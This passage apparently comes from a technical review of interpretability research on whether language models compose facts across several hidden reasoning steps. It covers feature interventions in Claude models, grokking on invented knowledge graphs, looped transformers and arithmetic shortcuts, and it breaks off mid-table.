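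Yu and colleagues then added "back attention", which lets lower layers use hidden states from higher ones. On arithmetic, a one-layer model trained from scratch with back attention matched a two-layer model without it. Adding it to four pretrained models also raised their accuracy across five datasets. Unlike back-patching, it doesn't require searching for the right layers using the known correct answer. But because back attention changes the model, the improvement shows that giving lower layers access to higher layers' hidden states is useful, not why the unchanged model failed on any particular question.

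### Changing Texas to California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and replaced the bridge entity with another to see whether the answer would change to match.

The researchers first trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. It has 30 million features, each active on only a small share of text and often corresponding to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to "Austin", and grouped those with similar meanings. One path led from the Dallas features to the Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

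The researchers found this path in an imitation of the model, so they tested it in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged but weakened the features that prepare the model to name a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found in a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

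The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the new answer. But Lindsey and colleagues report that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A model can evidently use both on the same question, which makes it difficult to separate questions answered by reasoning from those answered from memory.

The experiment doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes. The researchers chose how strongly to activate California, and they suppressed Texas by setting its features below zero, a bigger change than removing them. When they replaced Texas with places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the replacement more strongly to change the answer. They also chose this example because the method had worked on it. They say their tracing gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of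 the prompts they try.

### Swapping intermediate concepts across many questions

Anthropic researchers made similar changes across a larger set of questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They used a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens, which allows for the way representations change between layers. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the hidden state h affects the final hidden states at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for the layer, and the reading is

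p = softmax(U Norm(J h))

This is the ordinary logit lens with J included, so the reading shows which words the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace it with "ant", they put the lens's directions for the two words into a matrix V, measured the amount c of each in the hidden state, and exchanged the two amounts:

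new h = h + V(swapped c − c)

The swap leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. After it, the model answered 6, the number of legs on an ant, instead of 8. A direct association between webs and eight legs would not have produced that answer.

Across 50 two-hop questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a random alternative of the same type changed the top answer to match the replacement in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already include some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap could change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layer stack than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has worked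 out the answer.

The researchers also found that much of what a probe detects about an intermediate concept has little effect on the answer. They built a probe for each concept by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it. The part of the probe that matched the lens's directions accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of its variation, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering through the lens's directions.

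The model can use the same intermediate representation for different second steps. When the researchers replaced the representation of France with that of China in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, the model gave the correct answer for China each time. In a broader test that also included months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked most reliably for countries. It worked poorly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because it represents them in a form that these directions don't capture. The method might therefore miss bridge entities that are numbers, such as those in Greenblatt's questions.

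To test whether the model needs these representations, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for the words the model was about to produce. The strongest version of this removal reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's scores for classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. But it also became worse at translation, summarisation and ordinary trivia, so the removal affected more than its ability to combine two facts. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

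These experiments are strong evidence that the intermediate concept is more than a by-product in these models. They don't show why the swap failed on the other 30 per cent of questions for Sonnet and Opus. The models may have answered those questions directly, without using the bridge entity, or may have represented it in a way that the swap did not affect.

### Final answers that become readable first

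Most of this work used two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* found the unexpected layer order when testing GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops.

The comparison uses Patchscopes at the end of the subject's name, where the bridge entity should appear, and at the last token of the question. In Llama 3, on two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable at the subject after 4.6 layers on average, and the answer became readable at the last token after 10.1. With three hops, the averages were 4.1 for the first bridge entity and 4.6 for the answer. With four, they were 5.6 and 4.2, so the answer came first on average. GPT-J's four-hop averages were in the expected order, at 5.4 and 9.5, but they come from only 42 questions.

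An answer that appears before its bridge entity probably doesn't depend on that entity, at least at that point. The paper attributes this to early layers recalling many facts suggested by the question, including facts from later hops, before attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant ones. On this view, the step-by-step route is only the most common pattern of recall, and the early answer acts as a hint.

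The hint could be little more than a sensible guess. A question that ends by asking for a country's capital has a fairly short list of possible answers, and a model could favour a well-known city before identifying the country. The researchers filtered out noisy Patchscopes results and found that a few extreme questions did not account for the reversal, but neither check would rule out a good guess.

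Evidence that this early information can still affect the answer comes from replacing hidden states with ones from a run with noise added to the subject's name. In GPT-J, replacing the early-layer states at the last few tokens did more damage than replacing those at the subject, and the damage increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3, which answered more of the questions correctly, replacing the early-layer states at the last few tokens did much less damage. Llama 3 seems to rely more on what it computes at the subject, even though an answer is already readable at the end of the question.

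In both models, the answer also becomes much easier to read at the last token in the deeper layers. An early guess followed by a slower computation would produce this pattern, and would also fit the intervention results from the Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports one clear example of intermediate results appearing in order over more than one step. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reaches the top of the lens's ranking first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 comes last. Activation patching confirmed that each value matters at the corresponding depth. But arithmetic gives the model less opportunity to guess, so factual questions of the same length may work differently.

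The recall-and-selection account is hard to test because it allows the bridge entity and the answer to appear in either order. *Layer-Order Inversion* describes the early hint as a hypothesis and covers only two fairly small models. Its evidence on failures fits more easily with the other findings. When the models got every separate fact right but the combined question wrong, the correct answer was often no easier to read at the last token than the bridge entities, even in the deep layers. This closely resembles the competition that Yu and colleagues found between Leopold and Maria.

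## Transformers trained from scratch on invented knowledge graphs

When researchers train a model from scratch on invented facts, they know exactly what data it was trained on. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) does this with a knowledge graph, a network of entities connected by labelled relations. The main graph has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts, each using a different relation to link it to a randomly chosen entity, so the graph holds 40,000 single facts.

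Each entity and relation has its own token, which has no meaning outside the graph. If the graph described real people, the model would have to predict "Lennon" from "Imagine, performer" and "Yoko Ono" from "Lennon, spouse". In a two-hop example, it would have to predict "Yoko Ono" from "Imagine, performer, spouse", with no mention of Lennon.

Wang and colleagues randomly divided the single facts into two groups. The model learns every fact individually, but only 95 per cent of them also appear in two-hop training examples. We can call these linked facts, and the remaining 5 per cent isolated facts. Both groups involve the same entities and relations.

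This division allows two tests. The first uses new combinations of linked facts, where the model has seen each fact combined with others but has not seen these two combined. The second uses combinations of isolated facts, which the model has never seen combined with any other fact.

### Grokking

The model was a standard eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99 per cent of its training examples correctly, including the two-hop ones. It had evidently memorised them, because its accuracy on new combinations of linked facts had not exceeded 9.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on the new combinations rose until it was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call it grokking when a model begins to handle new cases long after it has fitted its training data. Accuracy on combinations of isolated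 facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

How soon grokking happens depends on the ratio

φ = (two-hop training examples) / (linked single facts)

At φ = 7.2, the model trained on 273,600 two-hop examples and needed the long wait just described. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7 per cent on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. The test at φ = 18 is much easier, however, because the graph allows only about 19 two-hop questions for each linked fact, so the model has already seen about 95 per cent of the possible combinations, compared with 38 per cent at φ = 7.2.

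Enlarging the graph without changing the ratio did not change how far generalisation lagged behind memorisation. Larger models learned in fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. A model that memorises must store every two-hop example separately, which at φ = 7.2 comes to about 314,000 items including the single facts. A model that composes needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items, however many two-hop examples there are. Training finds the memorising solution first, but weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, gradually favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made grokking occur sooner, as the explanation predicts.

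### The two-stage circuit

The composing solution needs two copies because of how the model arranges the work across its layers. Wang and colleagues traced this arrangement with the logit lens and activation patching. For the patching, they ran the model with one input token, such as the first relation, replaced by a random token of the same type, then inserted states from that run into the original run. They measured the strength of the connection between a state and the answer by the share of questions whose answer changed.

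After grokking, two states at layer 5 matter most. In "Imagine, performer, spouse", the state at "performer" represents Lennon. The state at "spouse" still represents only the relation, because the model can't apply it before identifying Lennon. The layers above layer 5 combine the two states at the last position and retrieve "Yoko Ono". Interpretability researchers call such a set of states and connections a circuit.

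The bridge entity was already readable at "performer" when grokking began, while the model was still relying on memorised answers. The hidden state at "performer" had a very weak effect on the final answer at first, but this effect grew during grokking. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* why the entity is readable so early. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "performer" is identical whether or not "spouse" follows it. Training on the single fact "Imagine, performer" already pushes this state towards "Lennon", so the logit lens will decode "Lennon" there even if the model never uses it for a second step.

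### Facts stored only in the lower layers

In this circuit, the lower layers have to store the performer of "Imagine", and the upper layers have to store Lennon's spouse. Training on two-hop examples pushes the model to store a linked fact in both the lower and upper layers. An isolated fact is needed only for questions about that fact, so one copy in the lower layers is enough.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that the first stage still works for isolated facts. The bridge entity and the second relation are both readable at layer 5. The upper layers fail because training never stored the second fact there. In these models, the training data determines which facts the upper layers hold, whereas in pretrained models facts might happen to lie in the wrong order.

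A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues taught the same kind of model attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and asked it to compare two of them. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model retrieves both values in its lower layers and compares them in the upper ones. After grokking, it succeeded on both linked and isolated facts. The architecture can therefore reason with facts that appeared only in isolation during training, as long as one lookup doesn't depend on the result of another. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers but could rarely name the element whose atomic number was their sum.

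### An unfamiliar first hop and an unfamiliar second hop

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only in combination with other isolated facts. Ye and colleagues, using the same kind of graph and model, also tested questions that combine an isolated fact with a linked one, and found three stages of training. The model first memorises its training examples, then learns to answer new combinations of linked facts, and later begins to answer questions whose first fact is isolated and whose second is linked. It never learns to answer questions whose second fact is isolated.

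To check that the position was responsible, they removed certain facts from the second hop of every training example but kept them as first hops. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as second hops, and did as well as before on the rest. It also learned to use a fact as a second hop sooner when the fact appeared there more often in training. This lends some support to the idea that pretrained models handle countries better than years as bridge entities because countries appear in that role more often in their training data.

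A model trained only on two-hop examples, without the single facts, still learned to answer new combinations, though it took considerably longer.

Ye and colleagues then used a method they call cross-query semantic patching to test whether the model uses the bridge entity. They take the state at the first relation in one question and insert it at the same place in a question with different relations. In our example, they would move the state at "performer" in "Imagine, performer, spouse" into "Hamlet, author, birthplace". Without the patch, the answer to the second question is Stratford. If the state represents Lennon in a form the later layers can use, the answer should become Liverpool, which answers neither original question. Such patches worked mainly in the middle layers at the first relation, and almost never during the memorisation stage. A direct association between "Imagine" and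 Yoko Ono could not produce this change in the answer.

The logit lens was much less useful. At layer 5, it decoded bridge entities reached through linked facts in 92.1 per cent of cases during memorisation, when patching hardly worked. In the second stage, Ye and colleagues also let the remaining layers process the state before decoding it, which recovered the bridge entity in 99.9 per cent of cases for linked facts and 98.6 per cent for isolated ones. At that point, however, the model could reason only from the linked facts.

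The directions of the hidden states matched the model's behaviour better. A model can identify Lennon from different facts, such as that he performed "Imagine" or that he wrote *In His Own Write*. Ye and colleagues compared the hidden states that different facts produced for the same entity, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. During memorisation, these states pointed in scattered directions. In the second stage, the states produced from linked facts became closer in direction, and in the third, those produced from isolated facts moved closer to them. Accuracy on the corresponding questions rose with each change.

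This pattern makes sense if the upper layers have learned to look up Lennon's spouse from vectors that point in roughly one direction. A new route to Lennon then works only if it produces a vector close to the others. But clustering alone isn't enough for correct answers, since in larger models and on three-hop questions, the states clustered early while accuracy rose only gradually.

Clustering also explains why an isolated fact can serve as a first hop. Training on single facts teaches the model to produce "Lennon" at the first relation for both linked and isolated facts. Over time, the representations from isolated facts move into the cluster that the upper layers can already use. The model could no longer use isolated facts as first hops when Ye and colleagues removed the linked single facts from training, or when they reduced the share of linked facts from 80 per cent to half or less.

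Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because it is a side effect of the shared position. That seems too harsh, because once the vectors match, the model finds the bridge entity and uses it for a second lookup, which is all that composition requires. But the result depends on a favourable mix of training data.

### Invented biographies

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, repeated the test with text much closer to ordinary language than sequences of arbitrary tokens. They used English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. Half of the people also appear in composed text, which states facts about somebody's friend or enemy. The other half appear only in single-fact biographies, and all their friends and enemies belong to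 that half too.

Karmim and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on this material, then fine-tuned them on questions about three quarters of the people in the first half. A model trained without composed text correctly answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions about people in the held-out half, but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions.

They then tried nine formats for the additional training text, including English sentences and structured records. Some formats named the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") and some did not ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). In the table, the exposed people are those from the first half whose questions the researchers left out of fine-tuning.

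| Text added to the biographies | Two-hop, exposed people | Single facts, held-out people | Two-hop, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge not named | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Records, bridge not named | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Records, bridge named | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| Records, both kinds | 69% | 48% | 1% |
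| Sentences, both kinds | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, both kinds | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| All of these | 71% | 80% | 1% |

No format helped with the held-out people. In most conditions the model recalled their single facts less accurately, because composed text took up 70 per cent of each training batch and left less room for the biographies. This lost knowledge doesn't explain the failure, because two-hop accuracy for held-out people was 0.00 in every format even on questions where the model got both single facts right. Larger GPT-2 models trained without composed text did no better, and a Llama-style model of the same size as the smallest GPT-2 reached at most 2 per cent in any format.

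The scores for exposed people are harder to interpret. The sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend already contains the friend's birthplace, so the model may be recalling the answer. With records that left the bridge unnamed, the model answered 71 per cent of the two-hop questions, but only 51 per cent of those for which it knew both single facts. If the two figures cover the same runs, it did better when it lacked at least one of the facts. This suggests recall, because composition would produce the opposite pattern. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the composed text teaches associations about particular people rather than a general ability to join facts.

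Text that named the bridge entity did not help on its own, probably because a model that has just read "Delia Crane" can predict "Ashford" from her biography, so it doesn't learn to infer it from Marcus Halloway.

Fine-tuning could not make up for the lack of composed text in pretraining. Karmim and colleagues normally fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights of the model pretrained without composed text, it learned the two-hop answers for exposed people almost perfectly, but its single-fact accuracy for held-out people fell to 1 per cent.

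### Showing facts in the second position

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Davide and Leonardo Venuto got a model to join isolated facts without showing it any composition of them, by changing where in the input the facts appear. Their result shows that an earlier conclusion by Karmim and colleagues doesn't hold for every training format. Karmim and colleagues had concluded that a model can compose facts about people only after training on text that composes facts about those same people.

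In "Imagine, performer, spouse", the second relation is the third token, but in the single fact "Lennon, spouse" it is the second. The Venutos therefore presented each single fact again with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Lennon, spouse". This moves "spouse" to third position and "Lennon" to second, the position where the circuit holds the bridge entity during a two-hop question.

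Their main graph was smaller than Wang's, with 200 entities, 20 relations and 4,000 single facts, but their model also had eight layers. With the extra format, accuracy on combinations of isolated facts rose late in training, as in grokking, and eventually reached 100%, whereas it stayed near zero without the format.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones it needed:

- When only the isolated facts had the placeholder format, the model failed to join them.
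- When all the linked facts but only some of the isolated facts had it, the model succeeded on part of the test.
- When they removed all two-hop examples from training, the model could not combine even the linked facts.

The first result is the surprising one, because the isolated facts were in the right position and this did not help. The Venutos suggest that the linked facts have to connect the new format to the two-hop examples. The upper layers already store "Lennon, spouse" for use in two-hop questions, so a model also trained on it after a placeholder can answer from the stored copy. Once the upper layers handle this format, isolated facts in the same format are stored there too. The explanation fits the circuit, but the Venutos measured only accuracy and did not check where the trained model stores the facts.

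On Wang's full graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on isolated facts rose but did not reach 100% in the same number of training steps. Giving the format to only some of the isolated facts did not help on this graph. Each entity has only 20 of the 200 relations, and this sparseness seems to slow learning.

### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that facts are stored in the wrong layers, another solution is to let the model use its layers more than once. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, so that any fact stored in one half was also available in the other. The model learned to combine isolated facts, although much later in training than linked ones.

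Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied such models in more detail. Their model has a block of four layers, f, and applies it R times within one forward pass:

h(r + 1) = f(h(r)), for r = 0, 1, ..., R − 1

Here h(0) is the set of input vectors, and the model predicts a token only after the last round. The model feeds every state back through its layers, whereas back-patching does this by hand for a single state. Unlike continuous thought, this design adds no new positions to the input.

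On Wang's graph, the block failed completely at joining isolated facts when the model used it once. With two rounds, it began to succeed after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four rounds it needed about 2,000. It first memorised, then learned to join linked facts, and learned to join isolated facts only once it was nearly perfect on the linked ones.

Kohli and colleagues compared the two-round model with an ordinary eight-layer model that does the same amount of computation. In the ordinary model, the logit lens could find the bridge entity even for isolated facts, but the second lookup never worked, however long they trained it. The two-round model succeeded with half as many distinct layers. This is good evidence that the ordinary model fails because it can't access the second fact, not simply because it has too few steps of computation.

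In tests with longer chains, however, the model's preference for the right answer over the most likely wrong one grew with each round of looping up to a point, then shrank. Kohli and colleagues call this decline overthinking.

### The identity bridge

To compose facts, the model also has to treat "Lennon" the same way whether it is an answer or the start of a question. A set of single facts doesn't require this. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested this by patching the state at "performer" in "Imagine, performer" into the position of "Lennon" in "Lennon, spouse". The model never produced the right answer on held-out compositions, so the state that led it to output "Lennon" did not work as an input meaning Lennon.

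Their remedy, which they call the identity bridge, is to add training examples in which the model has to repeat a bridge entity, such as "Lennon" followed by "Lennon". Models trained only on single facts and these repetitions could answer two-hop questions, although their training data contained no two-hop examples.

Lin and colleagues do not think these models reason in two steps. They analysed a one-layer model so simple that it only adds up a fixed list of scores for each input token:

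scores(x₁, ..., xₛ) = W[x₁] + ... + W[xₛ]

Each W[x] is a row that gives token x's contribution to every possible answer. The fact about Lennon's marriage raises the score for "Yoko Ono" in Lennon's row, and the identity example raises the score for "Lennon" in the same row. The fact about the song raises the score for "Lennon" in the row for "Imagine", so the two rows now partly match. Training by gradient descent tends towards a table W with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which favours tables whose rows share patterns. The row for "Imagine" therefore also gains a high score for "Yoko Ono". The relations only favour one kind of answer over another, so adding "spouse" is enough to select her.

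Without the identity examples, Lennon's row has no high score for "Lennon", and the two rows have nothing in common. Lin and colleagues prove both results for the case with one first-hop relation.

The simple model learns to associate the song directly with Yoko Ono, although no training example mentions both. In tests on pretrained models, leaving out questions whose first entity and answer appear together in the training text would therefore not rule out this kind of shortcut.

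A shortcut built by addition should be less accurate when a subject has many possible answers. If "Imagine" has nine first-hop relations, its row must favour nine different final answers, and the row for "performer" cannot single out the right one because it is the same for every song. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, both in the simple model and in GPT-2 models and models built like LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma. They take this, together with similar patterns in the output scores, as a sign that full transformers learn the same shortcut. The evidence is indirect, since a transformer could lose accuracy on harder tasks for other reasons. Accuracy fell less in GPT-2 models that started from smaller random weights, and Lin and colleagues connect this with closer agreement between representations in different layers.

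The Venutos tried identity examples on their own graph, where all 20 relations can occur at either hop, and again left every two-hop example out of training. Accuracy stayed at zero. They constructed their task differently, so this isn't an exact replication, but the result is consistent with the method working only when there are few alternatives.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, two-hop reasoning is impossible without identity examples, because the vectors for the starting entity and the bridge entity, such as "Imagine" and Lennon, remain almost at right angles. Wang's models succeeded on linked facts without identity examples, so two-hop training examples can evidently serve instead. Lin and colleagues think pretrained models already have a form of identity bridge from extensive practice at copying and restating text. That can't be enough, because Balesni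 and colleagues found that pretrained models fine-tuned on separate invented facts still failed to combine them.

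## Chains of three or more steps in models trained from scratch

The two-hop circuit that Wang and colleagues traced looks up one fact in the lower layers and the other in the upper layers. A five-step chain needs five such stages in the same stack of layers, and training may not produce them. Several groups have tested whether it does by training small transformers from scratch on longer problems.

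### Arithmetic with the steps in order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, used sums instead of facts, since a model cannot solve a new sum by remembering that two names often appear together. (They are not the Lin and colleagues who proposed the identity bridge.) One of their problems is:

m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22, b = ?

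Working by hand gives m = 11, then z = 0, then b = 22. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so results outside 0 to 22 wrap round; for example, 44 becomes 21. This keeps every number to a single token.

They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on problems of one to five steps. The equations were always in the order of calculation, and the model had to give the answer immediately. They built the training set from 25,000 different problems for each length from two to five steps. To prevent the model from recalling intermediate results, they removed test problems that shared more than the first step with the start of a training problem. The model solved every new problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99 per cent of six-step problems and nearly 90 per cent of seven-step ones, although neither length appeared in training.

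The researchers changed the first number in a problem and used activation patching to find which states mattered most. These states were at the end of each equation, in deeper layers for later equations. This is what we would expect if the model finishes one step, stores the result and uses it in a slightly deeper layer.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues tested what those states contain by patching in states from altered problems. In "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d", d is 15. Changing the beginning to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" keeps d at 15, while changing it to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4" makes d 9. When the altered problem had a different d, the patches continued to affect the answer after the second step. Their effect faded there when d was the same, even though the numbers leading up to it were different. The later layers therefore seem to use the value of d and not the numbers that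 produced it.

The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. The model failed completely with a window of six tokens, the length of one equation, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous equation. Together, these results are good evidence of stepwise computation over at least five steps.

### Varying the order of the equations

Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on the same problems with the equations in varied orders. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40 per cent. It was only slightly higher when the test equations were in the right order (43 per cent) than when they were in a random order (37 per cent).

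The errors depended heavily on whether an equation subtracts the variable, as in "11 − m", or subtracts a number from it, as in "m − 11". The table gives accuracy on randomly ordered problems by how many equations subtract the variable. Guessing would score about 4 per cent.

| Length | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| 4 steps | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
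| 5 steps | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

Lin and colleagues explain this with a shortcut in which the model adds up all the numbers with the signs in front of them and ignores the variables. If the second equation is "z = m − 11", this gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. If it is "z = 11 − m", the shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 after wrapping, but the right answer is still 22. Subtracting m reverses the signs of the numbers that made up m, and the shortcut doesn't account for this. The sum is the same whatever order the equations are in, which would explain why the model did almost equally well on every order.

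The shortcut is worth learning because only a quarter of the later equations subtract the variable. About 32 per cent of five-step problems should therefore contain no such equation, and these probably account for most of the model's correct answers. All four later equations subtract the variable in only about 0.4 per cent of problems, so the model's training included few of them. But the fixed-order model's training included no more, and its accuracy varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, even on seven-step problems, so rarity alone can't explain the failure.

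Patching also supports the explanation, although Lin and colleagues had to use a larger model that started from pretrained weights, because the models trained from scratch were too inaccurate to analyse. On three-step problems, only the states at the numbers and at the output affected the answer, unless an equation subtracted the variable, in which case the state at the variable did too. This model could evidently use an intermediate value when adding the numbers would not give the answer.

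In the experiments, the model trained on a fixed order computed step by step, while the model trained on varied orders learned the shortcut. Pan and colleagues, however, describe the shortcut as one that works on fixed templates and fails when the order changes.

The paper's title overstates its results. Lin and colleagues say the fixed-order model also relies on a shortcut, because it can always use the result it has just computed and never has to work out which earlier equation a variable refers to. This is a limitation, but the model still computes the intermediate results, which is what latent multi-step reasoning requires.

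### The same errors in large pretrained models

Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to four large models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They asked for an immediate answer, excluded replies that contained written steps, and kept all intermediate results between 0 and 22 so the models did not need to wrap any numbers.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent when no equation subtracted a variable to about 30 per cent when two did. The other models also became much less accurate, and the order of the equations mattered far less than the subtraction. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two of them, whereas a model that worked through each equation in turn should be less accurate on the longer problems.

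This makes the shortcut a likely explanation for these models' results, but the researchers measured only accuracy. A model using the shortcut would give a particular wrong answer to each problem, such as 44 in the example, so counting how often the models give that answer would test this more directly. Newer models may behave differently. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved most four-hop questions without writing out any steps when the prompt contained all the facts.

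### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) found stepwise computation in a model trained on shuffled information. The task uses trees of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the connections between nodes in random order, then names a goal node, which is at the end of a branch, and the root node. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. The transformer had six layers and only 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of new trees.

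The model writes the path one node at a time, but it can't choose even the first step without looking ahead. Suppose the path is 7, 3, 12, 5, 9. At node 7, the model may have to choose between 3 and another node, and it can tell which one leads to 9 only from the connections further down.

The model finds the node to write by working backwards from the goal, 9. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection at a single position and copies the goal to the last position. The second layer finds the connection that ends in 9 and copies its other end, 5. In the same way, the third layer finds 12 and the fourth finds 3, the node to write. Each layer after the first climbs one level, so a model with L layers can climb L − 1 levels, or five in this case.

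To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced one layer's attention output with its output for a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the level this layer was supposed to have reached. If the layer contributes only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The model did keep nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five connections.

On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the main path in later layers. Replacing the states at these positions made no difference on paths of up to four connections and very little on paths of five, but had a large effect on longer ones. The model also has a cruder fallback method, which favours neighbouring nodes that are not dead ends.

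The researchers trained the model on shuffled lists, but their detailed analysis covers only lists that start at the ends of the branches and finish at the root. They report that the model seemed to use similar methods on other orders.

The model needs this depth because it has to look ahead within a single pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that can solve a similar task by first writing the path backwards, from the goal to the root. Each node it writes then requires only one lookup.

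### Planning a written solution

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a mixture of written and unwritten reasoning. (A different Ye led the study of how bridge entities cluster.) They generated school mathematics problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, shuffled the sentences, and trained GPT-2 models from scratch to write out full solutions.

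The model writes out every calculation, unlike Lin's models, which have to carry intermediate values through a chain of sums without writing them. But it decides what to calculate without writing out that reasoning. If a problem says that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2 and asks for Y, the training solution includes the calculations for X and Y but not E. To leave out E from the start, a model has to work back from Y to find which variables it depends on before writing anything.

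On problems like those in training, the models' correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. A 12-layer model trained on problems with up to 21 operations also solved 84 per cent of problems with 32 operations.

To find out what the model had computed in advance, Ye and colleagues cut the text off before the solution, added the name of a quantity, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer depended on it. The probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time on problems with 21 operations and 95.5 per cent on those with 32. Another probe, applied before the question appeared, could identify which quantities depended on which others, including quantities not needed for the answer.

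The added name complicates this evidence, because the model processes it through all of its layers and might work out the dependency only after the name is added. A comparison with an untrained network shows that the trained model contributes the information, but doesn't show when the model computes it. The short solutions are better evidence of planning, because even the first line has to calculate something necessary for the answer.

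The probes also help to explain the model's mistakes. When the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe had classed that quantity as necessary in about 50% to more than 80% of cases, depending on the test.

Depth mattered more than size. A 4-layer model averaged 68.6 per cent across the tests, compared with 94.0 per cent for a 20-layer model with about half as many weights. The probe results may explain this difference, because early layers could identify necessary quantities close to the one in the question, but only deeper layers could reliably identify those several connections away. Ye and colleagues add that one layer may perform more than one step of this tracing, so the number of steps does not directly determine the number of layers needed. If the training solutions also included the planning, the model would not need the extra depth.

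### How data and depth grow with the number of hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, used invented facts to measure what each extra hop requires. They trained GPT-2 models on facts about people, such as who Jennifer's instructor is, and on questions that joined two, three or four facts. The small set of facts had 250 people and 10 relations, and the large one had 500 people and 20 relations. The test questions used combinations the models had not seen.

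The table shows the smallest training set tested that brought accuracy above 80 per cent, and its share of all possible questions. The last column gives the smallest number of layers that brought accuracy above 90 per cent on the small set.

| Hops | Questions needed, small set | Questions needed, large set | Large set with a curriculum | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (50%) | – | 3 |
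| 3 | 20,000 (40%) | 200,000 (25%) | 40,000 | 4 |
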